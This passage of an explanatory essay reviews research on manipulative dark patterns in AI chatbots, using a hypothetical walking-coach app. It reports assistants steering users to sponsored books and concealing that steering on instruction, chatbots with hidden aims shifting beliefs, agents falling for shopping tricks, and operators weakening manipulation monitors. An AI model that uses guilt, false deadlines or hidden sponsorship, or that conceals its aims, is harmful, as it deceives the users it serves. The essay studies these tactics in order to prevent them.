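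Researchers have started to build tools that check whole conversations for manipulation. In *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in longer exchanges, an AI judge lists the strategies in every turn before scoring the conversation on 15 dimensions. The DISARM interface gives users a running summary, styled like a nutrition label, of the share of replies that used a manipulative tactic and the hidden aims they served. Both still depend on spotting manipulation in individual turns, so they may miss a pattern in which no single turn looks manipulative.

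Checking months of messages also requires storing them, along with whatever the user has said about their health. An operator could reduce the privacy risk by storing counts, such as how often the coach mentioned rain, and deleting the text.

Features that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an emotional attachment, which the company later uses to sell things. A coach might be friendly for six months and then write, "I'd love to keep walking with you, but your free plan ends on Friday." The date may be correct and the user may have welcomed the friendliness, but together they make declining a subscription feel like ending a friendship.

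### Designing the app

Joshi and colleagues would forbid that message. They recommend that chatbots avoid emotional language and any mention of the user's bond with them when promoting a purchase. Several of their other recommendations suit a walking coach:

- Let conversations end, and never answer a goodbye with guilt or simulated distress.
- Make it simple to opt out, reverse a choice or delete an account.
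- Show people how much they use the product, and give them tools to limit it.
- Offer a version without the social and emotional layer, possibly as the default.
- Label paid recommendations clearly, and don't give them better positions than unpaid ones.
- Let users report problems, such as guilt-inducing language, inside the chat.

These are sensible proposals, but Joshi and colleagues didn't test whether any of them changes what users do.

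Poor design details can also undermine a good idea. OpenAI added a pop-up to ChatGPT that suggests taking a break after a long session. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, its two buttons were "keep chatting" and "this was helpful", so people who wanted to stop had no button for it. A companion app called Cute AI pressured people much more openly, with messages that begged them to stay and a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

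An operator can apply the symmetry principle by counting steps. If turning on reminders took one tap and no explanation, turning them off should take no more than that. The coach may still ask one optional question about why the user is leaving, provided the reminders have already stopped.

The operator must also decide how to measure success. The Bloom trial showed why time in the app is a poor measure. The user's later approval is better, but a book-buying experiment shows that it matters when the user is asked. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When an ordinary search page moved sponsored books up the list, 22 percent of people picked one, compared with 61 percent when an AI assistant had instructions to promote them.

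Everyone could then keep the book or swap it for a dollar. People the assistant had steered kept their books about as often as everyone else, and they enjoyed the experience more than people who had used the search page. An operator who asked only whether customers were happy would have found nothing wrong. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their books fell by about 5 percentage points among people the assistant had steered and by about 1 point in the search group.

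The coach should explain why it sent a message before asking whether the user approves. On Sunday it could write, "On Tuesday I mentioned the rain because you tend to go out sooner when I do. Are you glad I did?" Even then, users' answers may fail to reveal much of the undue influence. Of every 100 people, the assistant steered nearly 40 to a sponsored book, and only about 5 changed their minds when they learned it had done so. That may be because most of them liked the book.

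The operator also has to survey people who have stopped using the coaching app. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users delete the app in annoyance and 540 of the remaining 600 approve of it. A survey of current users would show 90 percent approval, but the approval rate among everyone who tried the app would be 54 percent.

### A pause before buying

Designers can also protect people by slowing them down. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested this. In the first, people read about an obscure food supplement and rated their urge to buy it from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.78 without a dark pattern and between 4.2 and 4.4 with one, such as "Only 5 left in stock".

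In the second experiment, nearly 2,000 people picked the product they most wanted from ten best-sellers, and most of them saw a dark pattern beside it. Some then paused to watch a two-minute video, list three reasons to buy or not to buy, or count the ones in a grid of ones and zeros. The table gives each group's average urge to buy afterwards. An asterisk marks a difference from the no-pause group that could be due to chance.

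| Message beside the product | No pause | Two-minute wait | Listing reasons | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Limited Time Offer" | 5.30 | 4.32 | 4.66 | 4.70 |
| "Only 5 Left in Stock" | 5.20 | 4.80* | 4.83* | 4.63* |
| "Item is in High Demand" | 5.27 | 4.71 | 4.55 | * |
| A positive review | 5.30 | * | 4.36 | * |

Listing reasons worked against three of the four messages, and waiting worked against two. Every group that paused also reported a weaker urge afterwards than before.

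The evidence that pauses protect people from dark patterns is weaker than this suggests. Participants spent no money. They only rated their urge to buy on a seven-point scale, which may not predict what they would actually purchase. In the second experiment, the dark patterns had no detectable effect, possibly because people already knew whether they wanted a blender. The pauses also reduced the urge to buy among people who had seen no dark pattern. They seem to have reduced interest in buying generally, which would protect people from tricks but also discourage purchases they would have been glad to make.

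For the coach, this means adding a delay before a payment but not before a walk. An operator could make users wait a day before the paid plan starts. Asking them to list three reasons against going out at a quarter past eight would probably keep many of them at home.

### Can users look after themselves?

Opponents of regulation often argue that people who care about dark patterns can avoid them. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, tested this claim with a fake video-streaming service. More than 1,500 people signed up and made six privacy choices, such as whether to accept personalised advertising. The researchers told half to protect their privacy as much as possible and the rest to choose as they normally would. Some people saw a neutral version of the site, while others faced extra clicks, preselected options,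 confusing wording or repeated requests to reconsider.

The dark patterns worked even on people who had been told to protect their privacy. The University of Chicago's *Designed to Deceive* reports that trying to protect it helped somewhat but still left people far from safe. Because these participants had just been reminded of what to do, someone signing up for a real service while distracted may well do worse.

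Kugler and colleagues found that a large majority of people who saw a clear "Do Not Sell" option used it to stop the company from selling their data, and a substantial minority got through dark patterns to do so. This is good evidence for making off switches visible. It also suggests that users who leave a hidden setting unchanged haven't necessarily agreed to it.

In conversation, people first have to notice that something is wrong. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people aged 18 to 29 compared pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one containing a dark pattern, in eleven scenarios. Thirty-one recognised unrequested product recommendations as manipulative, but only 17 recognised excessive flattery and 19 recognised padding that drew out the answer. The paper's figures for overall recognition are inconsistent. One is 310 of 374 cases, or 83 percent, and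 another is about 7.5 of the 11 scenarios, or 68 percent.

Both figures are probably too high for everyday use, because the researchers asked directly about manipulation and showed a neutral reply for comparison, which real users don't see. In one scenario, a chatbot praised a user for giving up their medication. One participant found this heart-warming until they read the neutral reply, which suggested talking to a doctor.

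In 57 of the 310 cases in which people spotted a dark pattern, they still preferred the reply that contained it, often because they found the reply pleasant or convenient. Some people enjoy flattery that they don't believe. That may be harmless in casual chat, but a beginner deciding how far to walk needs an accurate opinion.

Some participants who disliked the dark patterns suggested checking facts elsewhere or telling the chatbot not to advertise. Others thought users could do little except leave. Participants also disagreed about whom to blame. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company and 8 blamed the model, but when a chatbot gave dubious references, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. Users who think a guilt trip is just a quirk of AI are unlikely to complain to the operator, who could fix it.

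### Warnings during the chat

Software could detect some dark patterns for users. In the AI Watchdog experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used ten scripted dark patterns. Some participants saw a cartoon dog beside the chat, which barked and asked a question about a dark pattern when the software judge detected one.

People without the tool followed the chatbot's steered recommendations 72 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people who got warnings they could dismiss. Half of the unaided group chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of those who got dismissable warnings. Making people write an answer to each warning seemed to help less, as did teaching them about dark patterns beforehand, and neither approach was clearly better than no help.

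The warnings worked, but they did not make people better at reporting manipulation. Participants could flag any reply they found suspicious, yet 80 percent never flagged a scripted dark pattern. The warnings may have prompted people to look at the hotel's price. They may also have made people suspicious in general, since each person with live warnings got about four on replies that the script had meant to be honest. With only 30 people in each group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

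In the larger DISARM study, 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky choices. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards that aim without the tool, and 3.3 points with it. This is close to a best case, because the labels came from the chatbot's own plan. A user-installed tool can't access that plan and would have to rely on a judge like the one the researchers abandoned.

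Some people will instead hand the whole task to an AI agent that shops or cancels subscriptions for them. Agents from 2025 didn't reliably protect users from dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* (2025) gives examples of agents that failed despite protective instructions. One took a "Special Offer!" tag as a reason to buy, and another identified the way out of a dark pattern but didn't use it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that agents that recognised a dark pattern often failed to avoid it when doing so took extra steps, which suggests that obstruction works on agents as well as people. Today's agents are far more capable and may do better.

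### Why "this is an AI" changes so little

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Like the American notices for companion chatbots, this requirement does little for people who already know they are talking to one.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal.

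Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, by 13.1 points with the AI label, and by only 6.3 points when people had also read the instructions. The label alone gave people no new information, because at least 98 percent of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot.

The instructions gave people several pieces of information at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its goal would make most people wary. A disclosure that said only "this chatbot supports the policy" might have a smaller effect.

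Labels had less effect in the book experiment. Warning people that the assistant would promote some books, and labeling each of those books "Sponsored", lowered the share who chose a sponsored book from 61 to 56 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The shoppers may not have minded the sponsorship, since every book was free to them and a sponsored book can still be good.

Users of the walking coach need to be told about any aims they don't share. They already know it is designed to get them to walk, and they want that too. But if the coach suggests a longer route because a café on the way has paid for referrals, the useful disclosure is "this route passes a café that pays us" rather than "I'm an AI." Such a statement is only as reliable as the operator who supplies it, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

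### When the operator doesn't want the checks

The operator runs the message check, sets the judge's threshold and writes the reason that appears under each message. If messages that make users feel guilty sell subscriptions, the operator can remove the judge or set its threshold so that it catches almost nothing.

Many of these safeguards are unproven. Live warnings, disclosed instructions and short pauses have each worked in at least one experiment, but only within a single session. Expiry dates for goals, the full seven-step check and most of Joshi and colleagues' recommendations are still proposals. This is a fair reason to test them, but it doesn't justify sending people invented deadlines in the meantime.

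To protect users, the company that makes a model can set rules that operators can't override. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, bars operators from using the model to manipulate users against their interests. Such rules help only if the model follows them when an operator asks it to break them. In the book experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all promoted the sponsored books, with no significant differences between them. When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, 41 percent of people still chose a sponsored book, and very few could identify which books the assistant had favoured.

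Those models are about a year old. Their makers' rules also may not have covered recommending a book that someone may enjoy, since that isn't clearly against the person's interests. But an operator who finds one company's rules inconvenient can switch to another company's model, or download an open one and train it to follow the operator's instructions.

*AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act and California's AI safety law, SB 53, rely mainly on companies to assess themselves. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, prefers the model of European food law, which defines what is safe and has public authorities take samples. Rules on dark patterns can work. Strahilevitz says that research in progress finds California's privacy regulations are having an effect, although companies are exploiting gaps and inventing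 designs that the regulators didn't foresee.

Sampling sent messages would expose a judge that exists only for show. With the judge from the earlier example, about 2 of every 200 messages sent would be manipulative. With a lenient judge that caught only 20 percent of the manipulative drafts and flagged no honest ones, about 14 would be. An inspector could tell the two judges apart in an afternoon if the manipulation were as obvious as a false deadline, which the operator's records would contradict. It would take longer if the messages used guilt in a friendly tone, because inspectors would disagree about which ones were manipulative.

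The inspector would first need to see the messages. Anyone can look at a shop's website, but only the user and the company can see a private chat, so outside researchers often have to ask users to donate theirs. An inspector could open test accounts with a walking coach and skip a few walks. This would reveal an invented deadline that the coach sends to everyone, but it could easily miss guilt appeals sent only to the few users who give in to them.
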